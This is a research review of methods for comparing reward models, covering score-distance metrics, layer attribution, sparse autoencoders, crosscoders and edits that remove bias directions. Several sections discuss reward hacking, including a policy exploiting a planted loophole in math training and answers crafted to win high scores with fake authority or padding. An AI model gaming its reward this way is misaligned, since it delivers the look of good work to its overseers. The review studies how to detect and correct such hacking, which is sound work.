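A reward model usually scores a complete answer, so each episode has only one step, with the prompt as the state and the answer as the action. Shaping therefore only adds a constant for each prompt. An answer also has no random outcomes among which to redistribute reward, which removes the main reason for preferring STARC to EPIC.

With the starting policy as the fixed policy, the STARC transformation becomes

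r(x, y) − average score of the starting policy's answers to x.

A practical way to compare reward models is then to center each model's scores for each prompt and correlate the centered scores across models. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that STARC's value functions take a lot of computation, but here the value function V is just an average over sampled answers. EPIC's original transformation is less suitable because it draws actions independently of states, so it would pair prompts with answers to other prompts and score those.

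What remains is the choice of answers, and it can decide the result. For models r and s in the three-answer example:

| Answers in the comparison | Correlation | Distance √((1 − ρ)/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two common answers | 1 | 0 |
| All three, weighted by the starting policy | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| All three, weighted equally | −0.76 | 0.94 |

If the sample contains the rare answer, the correlation shows a disagreement that 96% pairwise agreement hides, even with the starting policy's weights. The sample would be more likely to contain that answer if it also included answers from optimized policies or from a deliberate search for high scores.

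The formal guarantees carry over less well to language models. Nyanhongo and colleagues already consider coverage a problem in a 10-by-10 grid, where an agent moving one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of at least 10,000 conceivable transitions. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10^511 possible answers of 100 tokens. With uniform coverage, the constant in EPIC's bound would be of at least that order, and no realistic sample could show that the STARC distance over all of these answers is small.

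All three distances are also unaffected by the scale of the scores, but the policy obtained with a fixed λ depends on it. Comparing policies at the same KL divergence instead of the same λ removes this mismatch, because multiplying the scores by a positive number doesn't change which policy has the highest average score within a given KL limit.

The covariance formula needs the fewest changes, since Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived it for language models and it takes scale and λ into account. But it describes the optimal policy, which training may not reach. In their experiments, best-of-n, with n up to 10,000, came close to the highest reward possible at each KL divergence. PPO, DPO and GRPO (a reinforcement learning method that compares answers within a group) fell well short. For policies trained with these three methods, the formula is better at predicting the direction in which the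 reward pushes the policy than the point where training stops.

### What this leaves for internal geometry

The optimal policy depends only on the starting policy, λ and the scores. If we knew both reward models' scores for every answer, their representations wouldn't help us predict their optimal policies. Internal geometry can therefore be useful only because we never know all the scores, or because training doesn't reach the optimum.

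In the first case, the representations would have to provide information about answers that nobody has sampled. For example, they might show that s responds strongly to a feature that hardly varies in the preference data, one of the directions those data leave unconstrained. Researchers could then write answers with more of that feature and score them with both models. A single similarity score such as CKA doesn't identify a feature to test. At most, it could indicate that a search is worthwhile, and it would have to do that better than using the same computation to score more answers.

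The second case concerns the path training takes. PPO can't directly reinforce a one-in-a-billion answer that the policy never writes, but it may still reach that answer in steps if the answers along the way score progressively higher, as when each added sentence of padding raises the reward a little. Razin and colleagues showed that training is slow when likely answers get nearly equal scores, so two reward models that give their highest score to the same answer could lead a policy there at very different speeds, or not at all. Geometry might help predict these gradual increases in reward, because a reward head that is linear in the representation raises the score steadily as an answer's representation moves along the head's direction.

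Ordinary training uses only the reward model's scores for the answers the policy produces during training. The exceptions are methods that compute part of the reward from the reward model's activations, such as the penalty on unusual activations that Yu and colleagues tested. With such a method, two reward models that score every answer identically could still train different policies.

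## What is found when the internals of reward models are compared?

Only a few studies have compared the internals of reward models, and most are small. They suggest that reward models with similar accuracy can compute their preferences at different depths in the network, and that the same internal feature can affect one model's scores much more than another's. The most promising methods list the features on which two models differ, but researchers have tested these methods mainly on language models that generate text, rather than on reward models.

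### Following a score through the network

In a transformer, every layer contains an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP sublayer, which processes each token separately. Each sublayer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. In a network with 32 layers, the final representation is the sum of the token's initial vector and 64 sublayer outputs. Because the reward head is linear, the score is also a sum (leaving aside a normalization step just before the head):

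r = w·(initial vector) + w·(output of sublayer 1) + … + w·(output of sublayer 64) + b.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) builds several tools on this equation. The reward lens applies the reward head to the residual stream after each layer, as if the network ended there. For a preference pair, the gap between the two answers' scores at each layer shows how the preference develops. Component attribution calculates how much each sublayer's output adds directly to the final gap.

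Activation patching runs the model on the preferred answer but replaces one sublayer's output with that sublayer's output for the rejected answer. The resulting change in the score includes the sublayer's indirect effects through all later layers, which attribution leaves out.

### Skywork and ArmoRM

Nadaf applied these tools to two public reward models with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, both from the Llama 3 family. Skywork's model has an ordinary reward head. ArmoRM has 19 heads for qualities such as helpfulness and safety, and a small network sets each head's weight based on the prompt. On a set of diagnostic pairs, Skywork was 93.5% accurate and ArmoRM 94.2%, so they must have agreed on at least 87.7% of the pairs.

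Nadaf used the reward lens on about 695 RewardBench pairs to measure the depth at which the gap between the two answers' scores first reached half its final size. This depth differed between the models. The table shows the averages and standard deviations, on a scale where 1 is the last layer.

| Type of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.26 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.22 |
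| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.34 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.24 |

This is the comparison's best-supported result because it rests on hundreds of pairs, but some of the difference may come from the method. The lens reads ArmoRM through the average of its 19 heads, while the model's actual score weights them differently for each prompt. Of ArmoRM's four pair types, correctness pairs also had the smallest average gap and the earliest and most variable depth. When the final gap is small, random fluctuations can reach half its size at an early layer.

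Nadaf also compared the two models' layer-by-layer curves on one representative pair each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and found correlations of 0.81 to 0.85. Curves can correlate this strongly even when their timing differs greatly. For example, if one model's gap grew in proportion to depth and the other's in proportion to the fifth power of depth, the correlation would be 0.82. The first model would reach half its final gap halfway through the network, and the second at 87% of the depth.

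Nadaf also listed the ten sublayers with the largest attributions for each type of pair. Any two of Skywork's lists shared nine or ten sublayers, while any two of ArmoRM's shared six to eight. Skywork therefore seems to use much the same sublayers for every type of pair, while ArmoRM seems to use more specialized ones. These counts compare lists within each model, so they don't measure overlap between the two models. On helpfulness pairs, the last three MLP sublayers appeared most often in both models' top tens.

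The two models also differed in their biases. Skywork gave lower scores to answers with confident wording or added formatting, and ArmoRM gave them higher scores. The effects look large (Cohen's d was −2.08 for Skywork and 2.40 for ArmoRM on confidence, and −0.95 and 0.91 on formatting), but each figure comes from only two pairs of answers, and none of Nadaf's bias tests used more than three pairs. These tests compare only scores, so an auditor could have found this difference without looking inside either model.

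A test that used the internals gave a conflicting result. Nadaf extracted a direction in activation space for each of six concepts by comparing contrasting answers. Adding any of the six directions to Skywork's residual stream raised the score. Even the confidence direction raised it, although Skywork had scored confident answers lower in the bias test. So did the direction for hedging, which is nearly the opposite of confidence. The directions therefore probably share something besides the concepts they are named after.

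### Attribution does not predict causal effects

Nadaf then checked whether the sublayers with the largest attributions also had the largest effects when patched, using one pair each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. The rank correlation across the 64 sublayers averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Three of the six individual correlations were statistically significant, and all three were negative.

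On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last MLP sublayer had the largest attribution, 5.6 points, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP sublayer changed the score by 30.3 points. Nadaf's explanation is that parallel paths can compensate for a missing late sublayer, while all later layers depend on the early ones.

The size of that change also raises doubts about the patching. The average gap between Skywork's scores for the two answers in a helpfulness pair was only 6.4 points, so a patch that only passed on the rejected answer's content would not normally move the score by 30 points. The two answers have different words at the same positions, so swapping activations position by position may create a mixture that no real text would produce. Nadaf acknowledges that patching can push activations outside their normal range.

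Two reward models with the same top sublayers by attribution could still depend on different sublayers. Researchers will nonetheless be tempted to compare models by attribution alone, because it took 10 seconds per pair, compared with about 30 minutes for patching all 64 sublayers.

### Do ArmoRM's heads match their labels?

ArmoRM's 19 labeled heads could make it easier to see what a reward model values if they measure what their labels describe, but whether they do depends on the test data. On 800 pairs from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, only the readability head favored the human choice in at least 65% of pairs. The safety head favored it in 52% and the helpfulness head in 43%. On RewardBench, whose parts each target a particular ability, 17 of the 19 heads reached 65%.

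The verbosity head shows why the results differ. It scored the human choice higher in 39% of the Anthropic pairs. On pairs of answers from another dataset, where the two answers differed mainly in verbosity, it scored the more verbose one higher 95% of the time. A head that measures verbosity well should be bad at predicting human choices where people prefer shorter answers, so accuracy on general preferences is a poor test of a single head.

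The heads also overlap in what they measure. On pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the safety head was right 71% of the time and the helpfulness head 67%. Scores from the helpfulness and correctness heads had a correlation of 0.94, even though the weight vectors of the 19 heads are close to perpendicular on average. Perpendicular weight vectors can give correlated scores if the representations vary mostly along a direction in which both vectors have a component. An auditor who compared only the weights would miss that correlation.

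### Breaking representations into features

A sparse autoencoder splits a representation into more specific parts than sublayers or heads. It approximates each representation as a weighted sum of directions,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + constant,

where only a few of the many weights f are above zero for any given text. Each direction d is a feature, and researchers interpret it by reading the texts that activate it most. At the last layer, feature j adds about fⱼ(w·dⱼ) to the score, so the reward head shows which features matter. Nadaf derived this formula but did not test it on Skywork or ArmoRM.

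Some features found in reward models are surprisingly crude. In one model based on GPT-J, an older language model, separate features responded to web addresses, to "I don't know" and to polite phrases. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. Removing the matching features lowered the score again, but not always to its original level. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) looked for safety features in reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Of 16,384 features in one model, the one that best separated preferred from rejected answers responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds such features into the model from the start, so that each score can be traced to a small number of them.

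In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) came closest to comparing reward models feature by feature. They took six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B and a public sparse autoencoder for that model. Using 500 pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain text, they found the ten features in Skywork's model that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting. They then set these ten features to zero in the other five models.

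The table shows accuracy before and after this change on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the formatting of correct and incorrect answers. In its hard pairs, the incorrect answer is better formatted.

| Reward model | All pairs, before | All pairs, after | Hard pairs, before | Hard pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM | 70.5% | 71.1% | 53.7% | 67.9% |
| Allen Institute, from Llama 3.1 Instruct | 70.1% | 67.9% | 43.8% | 52.0% |
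| Allen Institute, from Llama 3.1 Base | 69.9% | 64.9% | 51.0% | 52.3% |
| QRM | 69.5% | 67.3% | 47.5% | 56.1% |
| Tulu 3 | 66.5% | 60.0% | 33.9% | 62.3% |

The first four models' accuracies started within one percentage point of each other, but the same change raised one by 0.6 points and lowered another by 5.0. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models share formatting features but rely on them to different degrees. Part of the effect could instead come from the autoencoder's approximation, which replaces each activation and may fit some models better than others.

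The features themselves carry over between models, which is unsurprising because all six come from Llama 3.1 and any language model has to recognize Markdown symbols. Most of the features that responded to formatting were in the second to fourth layers, much earlier than the layers where Skywork's preferences form in Nadaf's study.

The autoencoder approximated the reward models' activations well in the first ten layers but much worse after that. Sun and colleagues attribute this to changes made by reward model training. Activations also tend to grow with depth, which by itself raises the raw error. Either way, a dictionary of features from the base model is least reliable in the later layers, where differences between reward models probably matter most.

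### How a crosscoder compares two models

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) trained separate autoencoders on two reward models that grade the steps of math solutions, and found features that distinguish reward hacking from normal solutions. However, training the autoencoders separately does not match features in one model to features in the other.

A crosscoder solves this by learning one dictionary for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. The crosscoder reads both models' activations for the same text and computes a single set of weights f. Each feature j has one vector for the first model, uⱼ, and another for the second, vⱼ:

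h₁ ≈ Σ fⱼuⱼ + constant, h₂ ≈ Σ fⱼvⱼ + constant.

The lengths of the two vectors show which model uses the feature. The usual measure is

‖uⱼ‖ / (‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖),

which is near 1 for a feature specific to the first model, near 0.5 for a shared feature and near 0 for one specific to the second. The two vectors of a shared feature can point in completely different directions, so rotating one model's activations doesn't affect the classification.

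The original training method can make shared features appear specific to one model. It adds a penalty of λ Σ fⱼ(‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖) to the approximation error so that few features are active. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) describes two ways this penalty causes the error.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a feature from the model that represents it more weakly. Suppose a concept has strength 2 in the first model and 0.4 in the second, with f = 1 and λ = 1. In the second model, a vector of length x gives a loss of (0.4 − x)² + x, which is lowest at x = 0. In the first, the best length is 1.5. The feature then looks specific to the first model, although the second also represents the concept.

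In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two features, one for each model. The penalty is f‖u‖ + f‖v‖ whether the concept has one shared feature or two separate ones, so it doesn't discourage the split.

Minder and colleagues found both problems when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Many of the 3,176 features that looked specific to the chat version were also present in the base version. Training with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch instead of penalizing vector lengths, largely avoided both problems. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK for this reason.

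Even without these errors, features specific to one model can be hard to interpret. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, found that these features tend to activate unusually often and respond to several unrelated things.

### What model diffing has found in language models

Crosscoders also tend to miss differences between models, because a feature that helps approximate both models lowers the training loss more than a feature that helps with only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model. In a simulation with 102 known model-specific concepts, this version found more of them than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false alarms.

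Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B. One feature specific to Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and one specific to Llama controlled claims of American superiority. Strengthening either feature changed its own model's answers as expected, but the features had almost no effect when the researchers translated them into the other model with a linear map. In a second comparison, they found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference they had not known to look for.

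Most of the model-specific features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. The results also varied across the five training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all of them, the American one in four, and narrower features on topics such as Taiwan in only two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken add that a feature specific to Qwen shows only that Llama has no matching direction for the concept, and Llama may still have the concept itself.

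Two reward models with the same base model may differ much less than Llama and Qwen do. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for such small differences. It adds a loss term for predicting the difference between the two models' activations using only features outside the shared part of the dictionary. Kassem and colleagues tested it on ten language models that other kinds of training had changed in narrow ways, such as teaching them a false fact or risky financial advice. The method found a feature related to the change in all ten, while the best earlier crosscoder did so in six.

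A control experiment compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative lengths of all non-shared features stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce a false difference. A comparison of two reward models would need the same control.

Simpler methods can work when the training was narrow. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues averaged the differences between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, using only the first five tokens of unrelated web texts. An AI agent given information from these differences identified the general topic of the training for 91% of 33 models. The best agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, although it could ask ten times as many questions.

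Broad chat training left little or no trace, and mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data also removed much of the signal. Reward models usually train on preference pairs covering many subjects, so average differences may reveal little about them. The method seems better suited to a reward model trained on a single topic, such as safety.

### Crosscoders for two reward models

No published study appears to have trained a crosscoder on two reward models. The reward heads would make the results easier to interpret than they are for language models. If the crosscoder uses the last layer, the difference between the two scores is approximately

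r₁ − r₂ ≈ Σ fⱼ(w₁·uⱼ − w₂·vⱼ) + constant,

once both scores are on the same scale. Each term shows how much one feature contributes to the disagreement.

The relative lengths of the vectors do not show whether two models use a feature the same way in scoring. In the earlier example, models A and B represent an answer's quality and length identically, but A scores only quality and B scores only length. A crosscoder would classify both features as shared and find none specific to either model. The formula would still identify the difference, because answer length has no effect on A's score but fully determines B's.

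Models A and C give identical scores, but C represents length ten times as strongly as A does. The relative norm of C's vector for that feature is 10/11, or 0.91, so the feature looks almost specific to C. The formula gives the feature no weight because neither head uses it.

The features a crosscoder learns also depend on its training texts. If longer answers are always better in those texts, the crosscoder will probably merge length and quality into one feature. Kassem and colleagues addressed a similar problem by including answers written by both language models they compared. Reward models don't write answers, but researchers could use the answers each one selects in best-of-n sampling.

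### One similarity score or a list of features?

A similarity score such as CKA takes little compute and puts every pair of models on the same scale, so an auditor can compare hundreds of pairs. Training a crosscoder for each pair and checking its features would take far more work. But an auditor can't tell from a CKA of 0.8 whether the difference between two models concerns formatting, safety or something that neither reward head uses.

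An auditor can use a list of features that differ between two reward models to decide what to test. If one model responds more strongly to a feature for confident wording, the auditor can write confident and cautious versions of the same answers and score them with both models. This also helps catch mislabeled features, such as the confidence direction in Skywork that conflicted with the model's behavior. Most of these tests may find nothing, but scoring a few dozen pairs of answers takes little time.

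If a crosscoder finds no features specific to one of two reward models, that is weak evidence that the models are alike, since training the crosscoder again might reveal some. A high CKA is also weak evidence, because CKA can miss differences in low-variance directions that the reward head uses.

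## Does internal difference predict divergence under optimization?

As of December 5, 2026, no published study appears to have tested this directly. A direct test would take reward models that agree equally often on held-out pairs, measure how much they differ internally, and optimize a policy against each. Existing studies cover only parts of this. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with different pretraining seeds diverge more, but didn't measure their internal geometry. Nadaf compared the internals of Skywork's reward model and ArmoRM but didn't train a policy against either.

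*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) relates the CKA between ordinary language models to their behavior when they interact. The regression coefficient on linear CKA was positive for all four sets of probe texts, ranging from 0.11 to 0.15. Geometry can therefore carry some information about behavior, but this result doesn't concern reward models or what happens when a policy is optimized against them.

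### Editing a reward model's internals

Researchers can also create a pair of reward models with a known internal difference by editing one of them. Fein and colleagues did this with null-space projection. To find a direction for length, they averaged the final representations of long correct answers and of short correct answers, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to a vector p of length 1. They then removed that direction from every representation:

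h′ = h − (p·h)p.

The edit has the same effect as removing the p component from the reward head, giving a new score of r(x, y) − (w·p)(p·h). The representation that enters the edit is unchanged, so CKA at that point is exactly 1. Edited models can be used to test whether a known direction predicts divergence, but not whether CKA does.

Fein and colleagues tested the length edit on grade-school math. Each reward model compared a wrong answer with a correct one that was either about as long or more than twice as long. The table shows accuracy before and after the edit.

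| Reward model | Long correct answer | Short correct answer | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 75.2% → 75.3% | 89.4% → 89.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 71.0% → 81.4% | 84.9% → 84.5% | 85.4% → 85.4% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 67.5% → 75.9% | 79.3% → 78.9% | 69.8% → 69.0% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 56.2% → 75.5% | 81.2% → 81.9% | 79.8% → 77.9% |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 83.7% → 46.6% | 49.5% → 45.8% | 26.4% → 24.2% |

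The edit substantially changed Skywork's Qwen3 8B model on long answers without affecting its benchmark accuracy. An edit for expressions of uncertainty had a larger effect. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered the accuracy of Skywork's Llama model by 27.1 percentage points before the edit and by 0.8 points after it, while the model's benchmark accuracy went from 89.4% to 89.3%. Edits for the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice list had less effect, and left the Llama model's position bias almost unchanged.

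Fein and colleagues count 257 cases across the five models where the uncertainty edit reversed a benchmark preference. They don't report pairwise agreement, so we can't tell how closely the edited models match their originals.

The edits also changed the size of the score gaps. In Skywork's Qwen3 8B model, the position edit reduced the average gap between preferred and rejected answers from 10.7 to 6.9 points, while accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. If all gaps shrank in proportion, reinforcement learning would behave as though the KL penalty were about 54% stronger. Policies trained against the original and edited models with the same penalty could then differ for reasons unrelated to position.

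Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edited the reward heads of eight public reward models directly. They built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one designed to win a high score, for example by citing fake authority or dropping a necessary caveat. For each reward model, they chose the three or four types of flaw in law, policy and compliance that it handled worst. They took the training pairs in which the model preferred the flawed answer, averaged the difference between the two representations for each type, and removed the resulting directions from the head:

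w′ = w − αPw,

where P projects onto those directions and α, between 1.1 and 2.5, sets the strength of the edit.

Liu and colleagues report average gains of 21.1 percentage points on the targeted flaws and 2.4 points on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, but their results for individual models average 24.0 and 5.3 points. Much of the RM-Bench gain comes from RM-Mistral, which rose from 44.4% to 65.1% and so is clearly not matched with its original.

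The smaller InternLM2 model is a better candidate. Its score on the targeted flaws rose from 58.9% to 78.9%, while its average on RM-Bench stayed at about 59.5%. But within RM-Bench, its accuracy rose by 12 points on code and fell by 4 to 6 points on chat and on one of the two safety categories.

### Were policies optimized against the edited models?

Liu and colleagues did not optimize a policy against their edited models. Fein and colleagues used best-of-64 sampling with answers from a small Llama model, but no reinforcement learning. On math problems, the length edit changed the accuracy of the selected answers by at most 0.2 percentage points for the four newer reward models. It raised accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4% for the older DeBERTa model, and this gain accounts for the whole average improvement.

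Fein and colleagues compared the answers selected by the edited and original reward models on general chat prompts, adjusting for length. The edited version won 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons for four reward models but only 46.2% for the Allen Institute's. The edit reduced that model's length bias, moving the correlation between score and length from −0.06 to −0.01, but its selections were worse. Fein and colleagues don't report how often the two versions selected the same answer.

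Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used reinforcement learning but edited the reward model's score instead of its internals. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against Skywork's Llama-based reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens of the answer, with four seeds for each setting.

| | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
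| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but also made the policy more overconfident and less accurate, although accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. This is good causal evidence that rewards that differ in one known feature can produce policies that also differ in other ways. However, the penalty was large, so the two rewards probably disagreed on many pairs of answers with different lengths.

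*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) found a similar effect with scores from a critic, a network trained to predict an answer's eventual reward. A policy trained on the raw score shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps, and its validation accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. The researchers again edited the score, correcting its length bias to different degrees, and the policies' answer lengths changed accordingly.

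### Why the starting policy matters

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no evaluation on a fixed test set can reliably distinguish a successful edit to a reward model from a harmful one, even if the evaluator knows the true reward. In their proof, answers have three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds up all three, the true reward is quality alone, and the edit removes length from the sum. The three features are uncorrelated in the test set.

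Suppose the starting policy's answers follow a Gaussian distribution in which each feature has variance 1. The optimal policy for a linear reward then has the same distribution, shifted in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the KL penalty coefficient. Removing length from the reward changes the policy's average quality by

−(correlation of length and quality in the starting policy's answers) / λ.

The edit raises quality by 0.5/λ if that correlation is −0.5 and lowers quality by the same amount if the correlation is +0.5. The correlation between length and confidence determines the change in confidence in the same way. The test results are identical in every case because only the starting policy differs.

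The internals of the original and edited reward models don't change with the policy that developers optimize, but the effect of the edit can reverse from one policy to another. No measure of the two models on a fixed set of texts, including internal geometry, can predict that reversal. To predict it, the probe inputs need to include samples from the policy that developers will optimize.

### Internal signals in the policy

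Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of reward hacking inside the policy during training. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math problems with a planted loophole and found the main direction in which each weight matrix had changed from its starting weights. In a run without hacking, the directions at steps 20 and 80 had an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. In a run with hacking, the similarity was roughly 0.2 lower, and in some layers it was below 0.1.

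They then restricted training to directions from a short period of clean supervised training. After two epochs, the true reward was 0.51 to 0.53, whereas it fell to zero with ordinary reinforcement learning. The update directions therefore affect whether hacking takes over. These directions may be less useful as an early warning, because the ordinary policy was already exploiting the loophole heavily by about step 50, between the two checkpoints the researchers compared.

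*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied the policy's hidden states instead of its weights. In the deep layers, answers with more similar hidden states received more similar rewards. The researchers fed these states into the reward model and kept updating a small part of the reward model during training. For a Llama 3 policy, this raised the length-controlled win rate on a chat benchmark from 28.4% to 34.5%. Replacing the states with random noise lowered the win rate to 25.4%, so the states contained useful information.

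Neither study compares two reward models. Deng and colleagues compare one policy at different times, and Huang and colleagues relate a policy's states to rewards from one model. Two reward models could each give similar scores to similar answers but rank very different answers in opposite orders. Researchers could train one starting policy against two reward models and compare the update directions, but this would measure divergence after training rather than predict it.

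### The case for prediction

The seed experiments suggest that reward models sharing a base model share more errors. These models also begin fine-tuning with identical geometry, which is a reason to expect reward models with more similar geometry to diverge less under optimization. But developers usually know which base model they used, so measuring geometry is helpful only if it also predicts which pairs will diverge more among pairs that are related in the same way, such as those sharing a base model. Even reward models with the same pretraining seed often select different answers, so a shared base model leaves some differences unexplained.

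A stronger argument is that internals can reveal sensitivities that the available test answers don't expose, because a direction found in one domain can affect scores in another. Fein and colleagues found their length direction using only grade-school math, but removing it reduced the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and answer length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. Liu and colleagues found their directions in texts about law, policy and compliance, and removing them raised accuracy on hard code pairs for five of the eight reward models.

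In both studies, however, the researchers already knew what kind of flaw to look for. They had to write contrasting answers to find the direction, and they could have detected the flaw just by scoring those answers. The internal method helps more with correcting a known bias than with discovering an unknown one, although a crosscoder might help with discovery.

Some biases also don't correspond to a single direction. When Fein and colleagues removed a direction for agreeing with the user from the Allen Institute's model, it adopted users' correct suggestions on math questions less often (from 96.3% to 27.6%) but adopted wrong ones more often (from 75.6% to 88.7%).

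### The case against prediction

Two reward models can have different internal geometry but identical scores, so a large internal distance may be harmless. We could count only the differences that affect the score, but at the last layer this amounts to comparing the scores themselves. To add information beyond the scores, a geometric measure would have to draw on earlier layers, or on directions that the reward head uses but that hardly vary in the sample.

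Another objection is that the result depends on the probe inputs. In the multi-agent study, the coefficient on CKA was similar whether the probe texts were encyclopedia articles, math problems or questions about common misconceptions, and correcting CKA for sample size changed it by only 0.001. But reward models trained on the same preference data may differ mainly on answers unlike those in the data, which is another reason to include the policy's samples among the probe inputs.

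The most serious objection is that comparing scores may be enough. For best-of-64, disagreement on ordinary pairs of answers already predicted how much of the gain carried over to other reward models. For optimal policies, the covariance formula estimates the effect from scored samples. A reward model already computes its final representation when it scores an answer, so CKA takes little extra compute, but it is useful only if it adds information about rare answers.

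### An experiment that would decide the question

A convincing test needs many reward models, since two or three could differ for any number of reasons. One feasible design has five steps:

1. Train 24 reward models on the same preference data, with four seeds for each of six base models. This gives 276 pairs, 36 of which share a base model.
2. Select models with nearly equal accuracy, and compare only pairs with similar pairwise agreement on held-out data. Same-base pairs will probably agree more often, so some models may need different subsets of the data to create enough overlap.
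3. Measure debiased CKA on held-out preference data and on samples from the starting policy. Use the difference between the representations of two answers to the same prompt, and choose the main layer and measure in advance.
4. Optimize the same starting policy against each reward model with best-of-16, best-of-256 and reinforcement learning, and compare the trained policies at several fixed KL divergences. Repeat each reinforcement learning run with another seed to see how much policies differ when the reward model is the same.
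5. Score every policy with every reward model.

Let Gᵢ(j) be the increase in reward model i's average score when the policy is optimized against reward model j. The divergence between the two is then

D = 1 − ½ [Gᵢ(j)/Gᵢ(i) + Gⱼ(i)/Gⱼ(j)].

D is 0 if each policy achieves the full gain under the other reward model, and 1 if none of the gain carries over on average. It exceeds 1 if optimizing for one model mostly lowers the other's score. For the reward models r and s in the earlier three-answer example, which agree on 96% of pairs, D is about 2.0 at λ = 1. The ratios become unstable if a policy barely improves under its own reward model, so researchers should exclude such runs. They would need human judges or another outside standard to tell which of two diverging policies is better.

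The main analysis should first predict D from score disagreement on the starting policy's samples, then check whether adding geometry improves the prediction. If geometry provides information about rare answers, it should improve the prediction only slightly for best-of-16 and more as optimization gets stronger. If it adds nothing at any strength, auditors would do better to score more answers than to measure geometry.

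### Testing for statistical significance

The 276 pairs are not independent, because each reward model appears in 23 of them. One unusual model could create an apparent relationship across all 23, and an ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence. Studies of language models have the same problem. Usama and Chang, for example, had 91 pairs from only 14 models, and used permutation tests for their main comparisons.

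*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) is a useful template. The researchers trained 48 small models, three for each of 16 mathematical properties, and tested whether models of related properties had higher CKA than models of unrelated ones. They kept the table of CKA values fixed and shuffled the property labels 100,000 times, recomputing the difference in CKA between the eight related pairs of properties and the other 112 after each shuffle.

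For reward models, researchers would first subtract the part of the geometric distances that score disagreement predicts. They would then shuffle the model labels on the remaining distances and keep the divergences fixed. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a relationship at least as strong as the observed one.

A permutation test should shuffle labels only among reward models with the same base model. Otherwise, geometry could appear to predict divergence only because it identifies the base model. With four seeds for each of six base models, there are about 191 million possible shuffles. A separate test could shuffle whole base models to see whether geometry predicts which ones diverge most. Six base models allow 720 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, compared with 0.04 for four base models.

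Even a significant result would only show a correlation, but editing reward models could provide a causal test. Researchers could remove a known direction from one copy of a reward model and a random direction from another, adjusting the edits so that both copies disagree equally with the original on the starting policy's samples. If the policy trained against the first copy changes more in the expected feature, the direction helps predict that change beyond what the amount of score disagreement predicts.

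### Public reward models that could serve

Skywork's second-generation reward models are the best public starting point for comparing base models. They share a training process and include versions based on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The two 8B models are not closely matched, since their RewardBench 2 scores differ by 4 percentage points.

RM-Mistral and FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, which have different base models, were closer on Liu and colleagues' benchmark, where they averaged 71.0% and 71.8%, than on RM-Bench, where they scored 44.4% and 50.5%. Four of the Llama 3.1 reward models that Sun and colleagues edited, including two from the Allen Institute, share a base model and had RM-Bench accuracies within one point of each other.

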